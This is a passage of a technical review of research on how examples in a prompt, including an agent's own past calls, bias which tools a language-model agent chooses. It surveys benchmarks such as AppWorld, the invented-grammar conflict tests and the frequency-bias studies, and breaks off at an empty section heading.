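A more demanding test changes how the tools work. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to look up places with 12 tools. During training, one tool turned a name into coordinates, another turned coordinates into a phone number, and a third turned a phone number into a name. The researchers then reversed all three lookups and updated the documentation to match. To get from a name to coordinates, the model now had to find the phone number first.

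They trained one copy of the model by fine-tuning it on correct trajectories, and another by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without prescribing the steps. Both did much worse after the reversal, and often kept to the old order even though the documentation stated the new one. The fine-tuned copy lost 28% of its accuracy, compared with 8.5% for the model before training. The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept at least 96% of its accuracy when synonyms replaced a tool's name, so a test based on renaming alone would have missed its difficulty with an unfamiliar order of steps.

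### Tools absent from fine-tuning

Much of the recent work on unseen tools trains a model on some tools and tests it on others. The results range from near failure to almost no loss. *Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system with 1,836 tools, 837 of which were missing from its training data. The system selected the right tool for 35.1% of questions about seen tools and 10.4% of those about unseen ones. Random guessing among so many tools would almost never succeed, so some of what the system learned carried over to new tools, though not much. An earlier method, ToolkenGPT, scored 0.0% on the unseen tools. It learns a separate vocabulary item for each tool in training, so it cannot select a new one.

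At the other extreme, *AutoTool* (2025) reports a drop of less than 2% on two benchmarks when the agent could use only the 886 of 1,346 tools that it had not seen in training. But if the new tools do much the same jobs as the old ones, as one calculator does the job of another, a small drop is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a tool with an unfamiliar function.

It helps to measure how unfamiliar a tool is, as Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*. Their method, ToolMaster, trains a model to try out tools before it starts the task. They were worried that a model given a new tool called `jokes_of_the_day` might call `search` instead, simply because `search` was common in its training data. As a baseline, they trained the same model on correct trajectories without any trials.

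ToolMaster and a baseline model were tested on ToolHop, a benchmark in which the output of one tool often becomes the input of the next. The tools were sorted into groups of low, medium and high similarity to the training tools, based on their documentation. The test used a sample of 330 tasks that each required tools from all three groups. The baseline model called the tools most similar to its training tools more often than the others, while ToolMaster called tools from all three groups about equally often.

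This is direct evidence about tool choice, which most of the studies above lack. It also resembles the bias that examples in a prompt might cause, except that the source here is training trajectories. It is less conclusive because there is no comparable count for the model before training, which may already have favored those tools because they do common jobs. Also, a model that tries out unfamiliar tools will call them more often, so ToolMaster's even spread may partly reflect its trials rather than better tool choice.

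Scores on other benchmarks do suggest that imitating correct trajectories can make a model worse. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of tasks on TMDB, which fits the suspicion that it had seen the service in pretraining. Fine-tuning on successful trajectories from a stronger model lowered this to 65%, while ToolMaster raised it to 86%. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the corresponding scores were 79%, 70% and 82%. On ToolHop, however, the same kind of fine-tuning helped both models, so imitation does not always reduce performance with new tools.

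### What success with an unseen tool shows

Suppose the office agent receives a new tool, `policy_desk`, which searches the company's rules, and calls it correctly for the handbook question. The agent cannot have copied the tool from an example, because no example contains it. If the tool was also absent from the model's training, the agent must have got its name and arguments from the documentation. This rules out the simplest kinds of copying.

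But the agent may not have planned. It may have matched "rules" in the request to "rules" in the description. If the task takes several calls, it may have copied a sequence from an example, such as a search followed by an email, and filled in new names. The reversed lookups in Lv and colleagues' experiment help test for this because a model that follows a familiar sequence gets them wrong. Even success on such a task wouldn't show whether irrelevant examples influence the agent.

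Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that ignores `policy_desk` may be copying its examples, following a habit from training, or struggling with poor documentation. The tool may also never have reached the prompt. When there are too many tools to list, the harness retrieves the ones that seem relevant, and examples can bias this step before the model makes any choice. According to *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026), adding records of past use to the search index makes it less likely to return tools that nobody has used yet.

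## Tests in which examples improve tool calling

Well-chosen examples can nearly double an agent's success rate. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o everyday tasks such as requesting money from a friend on Venmo. It completed 35.1% of them without examples and 65.8% when shown two solved tasks chosen to suit each new one. Gains like this are a good reason to use examples, but they are weaker evidence about how an agent chooses its tools, because an agent can also gain a lot by copying examples that resemble the task.

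### Whole trajectories and short snippets

The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Amazon, and 457 functions for operating them. The agent writes short Python programs that call these functions. Unlike the AlfWorld agents, it can look up the documentation for any function, so it doesn't depend on examples to learn which functions exist. AppWorld counts a task as solved only if the agent made all the required changes and no others, so an agent that sent an extra email because its example included one would fail.

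Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o produce its own examples. The model attempted 147 training tasks, a program checked the results, and they added each successful attempt to the pool of examples for later attempts. The model eventually solved 141 of the tasks.

They then compared several ways of choosing examples for 168 test tasks. The fixed example was the same handwritten trajectory for every task. A random example came from the pool, and a similar example was the trajectory whose task description was closest in meaning to the new task's. They also chose some pairs of trajectories jointly, to cover as much of the new task as possible.

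| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved (%) | Tasks solved in repeated runs (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| One fixed | 50.6 | 40.5 | 14.6 |
| One random | 58.9 | 43.5 | 14.8 |
| One similar | 64.0 | 57.1 | 13.4 |
| Two random | 58.9 | 45.8 | 13.8 |
| Two similar | 63.7 | 57.1 | 12.6 |
| Two chosen jointly | 65.8 | 61.3 | 11.5 |

A similar example raised the success rate by 28.9 points and a random one raised it by 23.8, so most of the gain didn't require a close match between the example and the task. Similarity mattered more for reliability, raising the share of tasks solved in repeated runs from 43.5% to 57.1%.

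An agent can still learn a lot from a random example, because almost any trajectory shows routines that are common in AppWorld. Every task ends with a call to `complete_task`, and many functions return their results in pages that the agent must go through one by one. Some of the drop in steps may also come from an instruction in the prompt that the agent need not look up a function already shown in an example. This slightly favours the functions in the examples, since the agent can skip the lookup. The prompt also included a warning that email addresses and access tokens in the examples were no longer valid, which presumably reduced the copying of arguments.

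Including two whole trajectories instead of one raised the average cost per task by 40%, so Gupta and colleagues also tried short snippets. After each step, they searched the pool for up to two earlier thoughts that closely resembled the agent's latest thought. They placed the matching steps at the end of the prompt, each with the action the agent had taken and the step that followed, and replaced them after the agent's next action. Snippets generally helped, though less than trajectories did, and added very little cost. When the prompt already contained the jointly chosen pair of trajectories, adding snippets left the success rate unchanged at 65.8%.

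Snippets seem more likely than trajectories to bias tool choice, because just before the agent chooses a tool, they show it which call it made in a similar situation. The study doesn't report how often agents reused that call.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the agent on 417 harder tasks involving apps that appeared in none of the pool's trajectories. The agent solved 33.6% of them with the fixed example and 38.7% with the jointly chosen pair. It could not have copied its calls to the new apps from the pool, so the improvement is good evidence that the agent learns more from examples than which tools to call. But the pair's lead was only 5.1 points, compared with 15.2 on the easier tasks, as one would expect if examples help most when they show the tools the task needs.

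The success rates don't separate better tool choice from better arguments. Improvements in the outer structure of the replies probably contributed little, because the researchers forced the model to use the correct format.

### LangChain's tests from 2024

LangChain's *Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance* (2024) reported even larger gains on two tasks, using OpenAI and Anthropic models that are now long out of date. LangChain had an interest in the result because it makes software for building such prompts, and the post ends by promoting its product LangSmith. But the company also published some unfavorable results, including that OpenAI's models gained little or nothing from examples on one of the tasks.

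In the Query Analysis task, the model read a technical question and chose whether to search LangChain's documentation, its blog, or both. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 16% without examples and 52% with three examples similar to the question, which LangChain selected from 13 handwritten ones. Three similar examples did better than three fixed ones and usually at least as well as all 13.

This task required a real choice between tools, but a call counted as correct only if the tool and every argument were right. The published reference answer fills unused fields with `null`, for instance, so an example might have raised the score just by showing that convention.

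In one published case, examples changed which tools the model called. The question asked for case studies of agents on a coding benchmark. Without examples, the model searched only the documentation. With examples, it also searched the blog, where LangChain usually publishes case studies. The model may have learned from the examples where to find case studies, which would be a legitimate influence, but it may only have picked up a habit of searching both places. LangChain measured recall, the share of expected calls that the model made. Recall doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, so a model that always searched both places would never have lost points for its choice of tool.

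The other task, Multiverse Math, gave the model arithmetic tools with altered behavior. For example, `add` returned the sum plus 1.2, although its documentation described ordinary addition. To succeed, the model had to make all the expected calls and give the correct final answer. Claude 3 Haiku's success rate rose from 11% without examples to 75% with three fixed ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 75% without examples.

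Tool choice was probably not the main problem here. In the example LangChain published, the model correctly called `negate` on −100, and the altered tool returned −100. The model answered 100 anyway, until the user told it to look at the tool's output. Five of the nine examples in the full set included a correction of some kind. If the other corrections were similar, they mostly taught the model to trust tool output, which is useful but has little to do with choosing a tool.

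LangChain also compared two ways of presenting the same examples. Claude 3 models improved greatly on Multiverse Math when the examples appeared as earlier messages in the conversation, but little or not at all when they appeared as text in the system prompt. LangChain suspected that the markup it had used for the text version caused the difference. The scores also fit another explanation, that a model treats invented messages as its own past behavior and continues in the same way.

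### Sample inputs for difficult arguments

When Anthropic introduced sample inputs for tools in November 2025, it reported a gain that clearly concerns arguments. According to its post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the samples raised accuracy on "complex parameter handling" from 72% to 90% in the company's own tests. The post doesn't name the model or describe the test tasks, and Anthropic was promoting a new feature. A gain of this size is still plausible, because a tool's schema often leaves out information that the model needs.

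The post illustrates this with a tool called `create_ticket`, which files support requests. Its schema defines the due date as a string but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", nor when to include the reporter's contact details. Anthropic adds three sample inputs: a critical login failure with every field filled in, a dark mode request with only some fields, and a documentation update with just a title. The model can use these to learn the date format and which fields go with each kind of request.

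Anthropic says that sample inputs can also clarify the choice between two similar tools, such as `create_ticket` and `create_incident`, but gives no figure for this effect. The 18-point gain is therefore not evidence of better tool choice.

Sample inputs can also encourage a model to copy argument values. The critical ticket sets `notify_manager` to true and allows four hours for a response. A model that reuses these values could reasonably be treating them as company policy for critical bugs, or it could just be copying them. Anthropic sensibly recommends realistic data in sample inputs, but realistic values are harder to notice when they are wrongly copied.

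### What developers advise

The three largest developers give different advice on examples, and none of them supports it with measurements of tool choice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples that closely mirror the real use case but vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up "unintended patterns". Using the same tool in every example can create such a pattern. For tool definitions, Anthropic used to tell developers to prioritize descriptions over examples. It still puts descriptions first, but now suggests sample inputs for tools with complex arguments.

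Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including examples and suggests dropping the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* contradicts this, telling developers to always accompany examples with clear instructions. Google also warns that a model may overfit its response to the examples if there are too many.

One of Google's illustrations shows how easily examples can change a model's choice. The prompt asks the model to pick the better of two explanations of how snow forms. Without examples, the model picks the longer explanation because it gives more detail. After two examples that favor the shorter explanation, the model picks the shorter one. Google presents this as a way to get concise answers, and it works for that purpose, but the same shift would be a bias if a developer wanted the most informative explanation and happened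 to choose examples with short answers.

OpenAI is the most cautious, warning that examples may hurt reasoning models. Its *Reasoning best practices* advises developers to try such models without examples first and, if they add any, to make them match the instructions very closely. OpenAI wrote that guide for o3 and o4-mini, which are no longer recent. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* contains no advice on examples, but notes that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to information in its context than earlier models. It urges developers to check the files the model reads for instructions that could influence it. If this sensitivity extends to worked examples, irrelevant ones might affect newer models more, but OpenAI gives no evidence either way.

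### Examples and reasoning models

Tests on maths problems give some support to OpenAI's warning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on grade-school word problems. Mathstral-7B, which its developers had tuned for mathematical reasoning, solved 83.8% without examples, but at most 74.2% with between one and sixteen worked solutions from the dataset. Examples raised the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B's score from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%, but it reached 81.4% without them when the researchers started its answer with "Let's think step by step".

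The style of the examples seems to have caused most of Mathstral's drop in score. When Pushkin and colleagues replaced the dataset's solutions with Mathstral's own, its score recovered to between 81.6% and 83.6%. Scoring rules can also create or hide a loss. With one example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when a program searched its reply for an answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked it for the final number.

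*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found similar results with examples selected for each problem. In most settings, eight retrieved examples did no better than none, and the study concluded that examples mainly helped strong models match the expected output format.

It is less clear that models that reason at length are especially vulnerable. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning by changing the rules of real-world situations, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, not a reasoning model, fell further on one set of rules, from 89% to 67%. Examples can also help a model reason. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on simulated airline customer service when it had a tool for writing down its thoughts and a prompt with examples of how to think through a request. The tool was significantly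 less effective without that prompt.

The maths and rule-changing tests didn't involve tools, and the AppWorld and LangChain tests didn't use reasoning models. It is unsafe to assume that a current reasoning model would gain 30 points on AppWorld from examples, or lose ten as Mathstral did on maths.

### How copying can raise a score

Suppose an agent copies the tool in its example with probability *c*. Otherwise it chooses for itself and picks the right tool with probability *p*. If the example shows the right tool for a share *s* of the tasks, the agent's accuracy is

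*A* = *c* · *s* + (1 − *c*) · *p*.

Copying raises accuracy whenever *s* is greater than *p*. Suppose the office agent picks the right tool for 70% of requests on its own, and its harness retrieves an example with the right tool for 90% of them. If the agent copies half the time, its accuracy rises to 80%, and the whole gain comes from copying. On the 10% of requests where the example shows the wrong tool, its accuracy falls from 70% to 35%, but overall accuracy still rises because these requests are rare. Choosing examples by similarity or following the common advice to mirror the real use case makes them rarer still.

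The AppWorld results don't fit the idea that the agent blindly copies whole plans. If it did, it should have done badly with random examples, which would usually show the wrong plan, but it solved far more tasks with them than with no examples. Copying routine steps could still explain part of that gain, since steps such as calling `complete_task` are right whichever example the agent sees. Copying task-specific calls would contribute mainly to the further gain from similar examples. To test for this kind of copying, one could check whether examples made the agent do worse on tasks where the retrieved trajectory used a function that would be wrong for the new task. Gupta and colleagues report only averages over all tasks, which don't show this.

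## Tests in which copying and following the rule give different answers

Copying is hard to detect from an average score when the examples usually show the right tool. Researchers therefore use conflict items, which are test tasks where copying the example gives a different answer from following the task. The handbook question is a conflict item when the only example in the prompt shows `web_search`. The most detailed study of this kind, *From Copying to Composition* by Yang, Guo and colleagues, gave 17 language models a small invented grammar that used made-up words instead of tools. Six models clearly favored the copied answer, eight clearly favored the one that followed the grammar, and three fell in between. The differences are large and hold up under several checks, but they don't show how an agent would choose between real tools.

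### Early tests with labels

The method comes from text classification, where a model reads a passage and picks a label such as "positive" or "negative". In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favored labels that were common in its examples (majority-label bias) or near the end of the prompt (recency bias). After three positive film reviews and then a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half of them were. On a test of factual knowledge with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, but only 24.7% should have. The researchers also replaced the new review with "N/A", which favors neither label. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Correcting for this bias raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

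Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and the scores of six models mostly fell by no more than five points. Their conclusion that models use examples mainly to learn the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect now looks too strong. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that Min and colleagues' result does not hold in all experimental settings. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that random labels almost always lowered the probability models gave to the right answer, at least on tasks the models could already do. They point out that Min and colleagues measured only accuracy, which is less sensitive than probability, and tested just one model with more than 20 billion parameters.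 They also found that nearly all models did better than chance at identifying which of two researchers had written a private message, which the models could not have learned in training.

Flipped labels can show whether a model is following its examples, which random labels can't do because they don't point to any particular wrong answer. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) relabeled every positive example as negative and vice versa, so that a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' scores barely changed. The researchers concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training.

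Later tests contradict the claim about small models. Kossen and colleagues found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters could partly learn flipped labels, though they remained less certain than with normal ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested learned them. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models cannot flip their labels. But in that study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews was 92.5% with correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The flipped examples clearly affected the model, though it did not consistently adopt the labels' new meaning.

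Training matters as well as size. Wei and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were worse at following flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on arbitrary labels restored this ability. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model given only examples did very poorly on a navigation task with flipped labels, while fine-tuned models did much better.

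Flipped labels make the examples contradict what the model learned in training. A model that calls a glowing review "negative" may have understood the review and applied the new rule, much as GPT-4o did when its examples defined the parrot as division. That differs from the copying that matters for tool choice, where an agent repeats a call that the task doesn't need.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) comes closer. Models had to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" referred to a dog or a cat, after eight examples that were all labeled "cat". This is like an agent's prompt in which every example calls `web_search`. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters identified dogs at most 12% of the time. The result for Qwen3-8B is the most convincing, because that model scored 86% with balanced labels and 0% when all eight examples said "cat". Four of the smaller models scored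 only 51% to 60% even with balanced labels, so their scores could not fall as far. One correct example immediately before the question reversed the effect, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

However, a model that sees only the label "cat" might reasonably infer that "cat" is the only permitted answer. An agent's prompt lists the other tools, which should make this inference less likely. The gap also depends on the format of the prompt. When Liu put the examples in a chat format, it shrank to 18 points for one small model trained to follow instructions.

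Even the length of the examples can influence which label a model chooses. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* describes prompts in which the examples with one label were all short and those with the other were all long. Models did worse on test items whose length didn't match this pattern. The effect generally appeared at around eight examples and did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. It fits the definition of bias better than the effect of flipped labels does, because length had no bearing on the right answer.

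### An invented grammar

Yang and colleagues put the rule and the misleading example in the same prompt. They adapted a method from Jean Berko's 1958 study of how children learn English word endings, which tested children on made-up words. A simplified version of one item looks like this:

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
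big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug = ?
```

The first four lines define an ending for each property. The next three show three of the four possible combinations, and the model must supply the fourth. "Big" adds *-or* and "many" adds *-nak*, so the correct answer is *wug-or-nak*. The closest example is "big one zud", which shares the word "big" with the question. A model that copies that example's endings will write *wug-or-um*.

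Every prompt had new words, endings and pairings, so no model could have memorized the answers. In the real prompts, each kind of line appeared twice, with different words each time, and the lines were in random order.

The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers. If *p*_c is the probability of the copied answer and *p*_r that of the answer that follows the rule, then

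P(copy) = *p*_c / (*p*_c + *p*_r).

Suppose a model gives *wug-or-um* a probability of 0.12 and *wug-or-nak* a probability of 0.03. Then P(copy) is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.80, so the copied answer is four times as likely as the other. But P(copy) leaves out the 85% of the probability that went to other answers. The researchers therefore also checked whether the correct answer ranked first among the four combinations of endings, where chance is 25%, and whether the model wrote it.

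### Results for 17 models

Six models had a P(copy) of 0.70 or higher, eight had 0.30 or lower, and three were in between. The table shows nine of these models. Its last three columns are percentages of prompts.

| Model | P(copy) | Correct answer ranked first | Wrote correct answer | Wrote copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
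| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7 | 3 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34 | 6 | 5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69 | 30 | 4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86 | 43 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.09 | 84 | 54 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100 | 93 | 0 |

A model can have a high P(copy) and still rarely write the copied answer. Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote it only 7% of the time, and on 75% of prompts it gave the word a single ending and stopped. A test of tool choice could have the same problem if the agent often called no tool, or called one that was neither in the example nor right for the task.

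Within the Qwen and OLMo-2 families, larger models copied less. In Qwen2.5, for instance, P(copy) fell from 0.86 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 7 billion. But size alone doesn't explain the results, since Pythia 12B copied and Qwen3 1.7B did not. Copying also showed no downward trend with size across the five Pythia models. They trained on about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than OLMo-2's several trillion, which may partly explain the difference. Long training isn't enough to prevent copying, though, since OLMoE still preferred the copied answer after 5 trillion tokens.

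The preference seems to come from the misleading example. When the researchers deleted the two lines that showed the closest combination, Pythia 2.8B switched to preferring the correct answer. Deleting two unrelated lines made almost no difference. Models also kept roughly the same order when arbitrary codes replaced the words and endings.

### Blocking attention to parts of the prompt

Deleting a line changes the prompt in other ways, for example by making it shorter. Yang and colleagues therefore also left the prompt intact and stopped the model from using selected words at the moment it answered. Transformers draw on earlier words through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can block it for particular words. They measured the effect on the margin

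*m* = log *p*_r − log *p*_c,

which is positive when the model prefers the correct answer. They blocked either the misleading ending (*-um* in the closest example) or the word in the question that calls for a different one ("many").

In Pythia 2.8B, *m* was −2.1, so the copied answer was typically about eight times as probable as the correct one. Blocking the misleading ending raised *m* to +2.6. In Qwen3 8B, *m* fell from +8.9 to −1.5 when the researchers blocked "many". Without that word, a model that otherwise followed the rule preferred to copy. To compare the two influences, the researchers subtracted the size of one effect from the size of the other:

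*D* = |change in *m* from blocking the misleading ending| − |change in *m* from blocking "many"|.

*D* was positive in the Pythia models the researchers measured and negative in the models that preferred the correct answer. Some of the Pythia effects were smaller when they repeated the calculation at higher numerical precision, but the signs stayed the same.

The copying models evidently read the question, since three Pythia models could use it to find a combination in the prompt, though they could rarely build one that wasn't there. To test this, the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the requested word with the one it formed when the question called for the other value, such as "one" instead of "many". The Pythia models then wrote the form matching the new combination 59% to 69% of the time if the prompt already showed that combination, but at most 8% of the time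 if it didn't. Five models with low P(copy) wrote the matching form 26% to 91% of the time when the prompt didn't show the combination.

### When the abilities appear in training

The developers of some open models publish copies saved during training. Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on each saved copy of OLMo-2 7B to trace when it stopped depending mainly on the misleading example. They estimated when the model passed a fixed threshold for each ability.

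| What the model could do | Training text so far (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the new word | 11 |
| Give the right ending for the first property alone | 76 |
| Write combinations that the prompt already showed | 224 |
| Give the right ending for the second property alone | 338 |
| Depend more on the question than on the misleading ending | 336–630 |
| Rank the correct answer first more often than chance | 1,464 |
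| Write the correct answer on at least 15% of prompts | 3,586 |

For roughly a trillion tokens of training, the question influenced the model's choice more than the misleading ending did, but the model's accuracy was still no better than chance. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed the change. Such a test could also miss that an agent has stopped copying its example if the agent can't yet work out which tool it needs.

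This order does not always occur. The researchers followed 17 training runs, a different set from the 17 models above, and seven ended with accuracy above chance. Three of those seven met all the researchers' criteria for the order. In one of the others, an older OLMo model, *D* stayed near zero while accuracy was already rising. When the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on the task, accuracy improved at the same time as the shift in influence or slightly before it.

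### Suppressing copying does not produce the right answer

If copying were only blocking an ability the model already had, suppressing it should reveal the correct answer. Yang and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a very small model. They identified ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words) that favored the copied answer. They then trained the model on another billion tokens, penalizing these heads for attending to the misleading ending until the heads almost completely stopped doing so. At the end, P(copy) was still 0.56 to 0.57, and the model never wrote the correct answer.

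Practice worked much better. When the researchers replaced 3% of the training text with documents that defined endings and then used them to answer questions, the same small model wrote the correct answer on 65% to 84% of prompts. A larger, 1.7-billion-parameter version reached 99%, compared with 1% after the same amount of ordinary training. Documents in which every requested combination already appeared with another word worked about as well, so practice on missing combinations wasn't necessary.

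The improvement carried over to versions of the task with codes or Quechua word endings, but not to other tests of combining rules. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on exercises that required it to use definitions from the prompt. It became better at following labels with new meanings, but its P(copy) on the word endings did not change. Resistance to copying therefore seems to depend at least partly on the task, which is a reason not to infer an agent's behavior with tools from its score on word endings.

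A similar mistake with an agent would be to assume that less copying means better planning. If a developer told the office agent not to reuse the tool in its example, it would stop calling `web_search` for the handbook question, but it might call `calendar_lookup` instead, which is also the wrong tool.

### The blind-copy probe

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) used a different test to find out whether models copy from examples unrelated to the task. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as translation, with solved examples in the prompt. They trained some versions of each model with random examples, some with the examples most similar to each training sentence, and some with a mixture.

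For the probe, the researchers put a paraphrase of the test sentence among the examples, then shuffled the translations so that each followed the wrong sentence. A model that looks for the most similar sentence should reproduce the wrong translation attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly may reproduce any of the others. The copy score is the highest word overlap between the model's output and any of those other translations.

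Models trained with similar examples had higher copy scores than the rest. The score is hard to interpret because one of the other translations is the correct one for the test sentence, so a model that ignored the examples and translated the sentence well would also overlap with that translation. A model that passes by choosing the most similar example is still copying, only more selectively. Malu and colleagues describe the probe as a stress test and don't treat it as a measure of behavior in normal use.

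Two outputs from ordinary, unshuffled prompts are easier to interpret. In one, a model had to translate into Tamil a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report. It instead copied, word for word, the translation from an example about a fire at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison. The two sentences had little in common except the word "Iraq". A model trained with the mixture of examples at least tried to translate the right sentence. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but a single shared word may be enough to trigger copying.

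### From word endings to tools

All of these tests use small, mostly artificial language tasks. Most of the models are modest open ones, and none was acting as an agent. The largest in the 17-model comparison has 13 billion parameters. Qwen3 8B already ranked the correct ending first every time, so today's leading models would presumably find the task easy. They might still copy when acting as agents with dozens of tools, long documentation and a request that several of the tools could plausibly serve.

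Real tools also bring back the problem of baseline preference, which made-up words avoid. Before it reads the prompt, a model should be no more likely to choose *-um* than *-nak*, but it may well be more likely to choose `web_search` than `file_search`. The experiment by Lin and colleagues on retrieved skills is close to a conflict test for tools, and their margin has nearly the same form as *m*, with the sign reversed. The models already favored the wrong tool without any skills, so measuring only with the skills in place would have greatly overstated the skills' effect.

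## Agents that treat their own past calls as examples

In the tests so far, a researcher or a retrieval program chose the examples. A running agent also reads its own earlier calls, including the mistakes, which nobody chose as examples. Manus says its agent makes around 50 calls in a typical task. Experiments with small models show that such a history can make an agent repeat useless actions. The evidence from more realistic agents is weaker because similar tasks often need similar calls, so an agent that repeats itself may be right to do so.

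Suppose the office agent has answered five questions about competitors' prices and correctly called `web_search` each time. The employee then asks about the refund rules in the handbook. The prompt now contains five calls to `web_search` and none to `file_search`, like Liu's prompts in which all eight examples had the label "cat". A developer who tested only the first question of each conversation would never see the agent copying its own earlier calls.

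### Why a repeated call may be right

*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2025), unrelated to the agent of the same name described earlier, shows how predictable tool calls can be. Jia and Li ran a ReAct agent in ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science experiments, and recorded 6,014 calls in 322 trajectories. The agent followed `go_to` with `look_around` 88.7% of the time.

Jia and Li measured this predictability with conditional entropy,

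*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ *p*(*b* | *a*),

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of consecutive pairs in which tool *b* follows tool *a*, and *p*(*b* | *a*) is the probability of *b* once *a* has occurred. A lower value means that the next call is easier to guess. Without any knowledge of earlier calls, the entropy was 3.50 bits, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about 11 equally likely tools. It fell to 2.52 bits given the previous call and to 1.93 bits given the previous two, equivalent to a choice among about four.

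They call this pattern "tool usage inertia", but the counts don't show that the agent was copying itself. An agent that planned every step independently would also look around after entering a room, because it needs to know what is there.

The rest of their study supports this innocent explanation. To save money, Jia and Li built a program that predicts the next call, mainly from past sequences, and makes that call without querying the model. The program could make at most 30% of the calls, and never two in a row. The agent's average progress on ScienceWorld tasks barely changed, from 71.6% to 70.8%, while requests to the model fell from 23.3 to 17.8 per task. A program that mostly repeats old sequences could therefore replace many of the model's decisions with little loss of progress.

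The program makes mistakes when a habit doesn't suit the task. In AlfWorld, agents often go to a drawer and then open it, so when the agent went to a sink in one game, the program tried to open the sink. In another game, it tried to put a CD in a drawer when the task called for the safe. A model that copied its own history would presumably make similar mistakes, and they would be just as rare, so they would barely affect an average score.

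To tell copying from sensible repetition, an experiment needs either a call history that doesn't reflect what the task requires or two different call histories for the same task.

### Frequency bias

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, wrote such histories themselves for bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. The model read a list of earlier button presses and their rewards, then chose one of ten buttons. A sensible player tries all the buttons and then favors those that give high rewards.

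Schmied and colleagues filled the list with random presses and repeated the last one up to 100 times. They had picked that button at random, so the number of repetitions was unrelated to its reward. The smallest model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, still chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. They call this frequency bias. Repeating successful actions can't explain it, because the rewards in the list often showed that another button was better.

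The 27-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time, not much more than the 10% expected by chance. Its weakness was different in that it settled on the best button it had tried so far without trying the rest. In ordinary games with ten buttons and 50 presses, it tried about 65% of the buttons, compared with 40% for the small model. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it nearly matched a standard algorithm for such tasks.

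Logs of this greedy behavior look much like logs of copying, because the agent repeats the same action in both. If `web_search` has given the office agent five good answers, the agent might call it again because it worked or just because it appears five times. Schmied and colleagues could tell these two causes apart because they controlled both the rewards and the number of repetitions. In most agent logs, though, the most frequent tool is also the one that has worked best.

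Reinforcement learning on bandit games reduced the small model's frequency bias but did not remove it. The share of choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions, but remained high when it contained many. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text as it began.

The difference between the two sizes is a reason to expect less of this bias in today's leading models, which are far larger and have had much more reinforcement learning. Schmied and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, a model family from 2024, and left frontier models to future work. Their buttons also had no documentation, so the model could base its choices only on the history.

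### Conversational inertia

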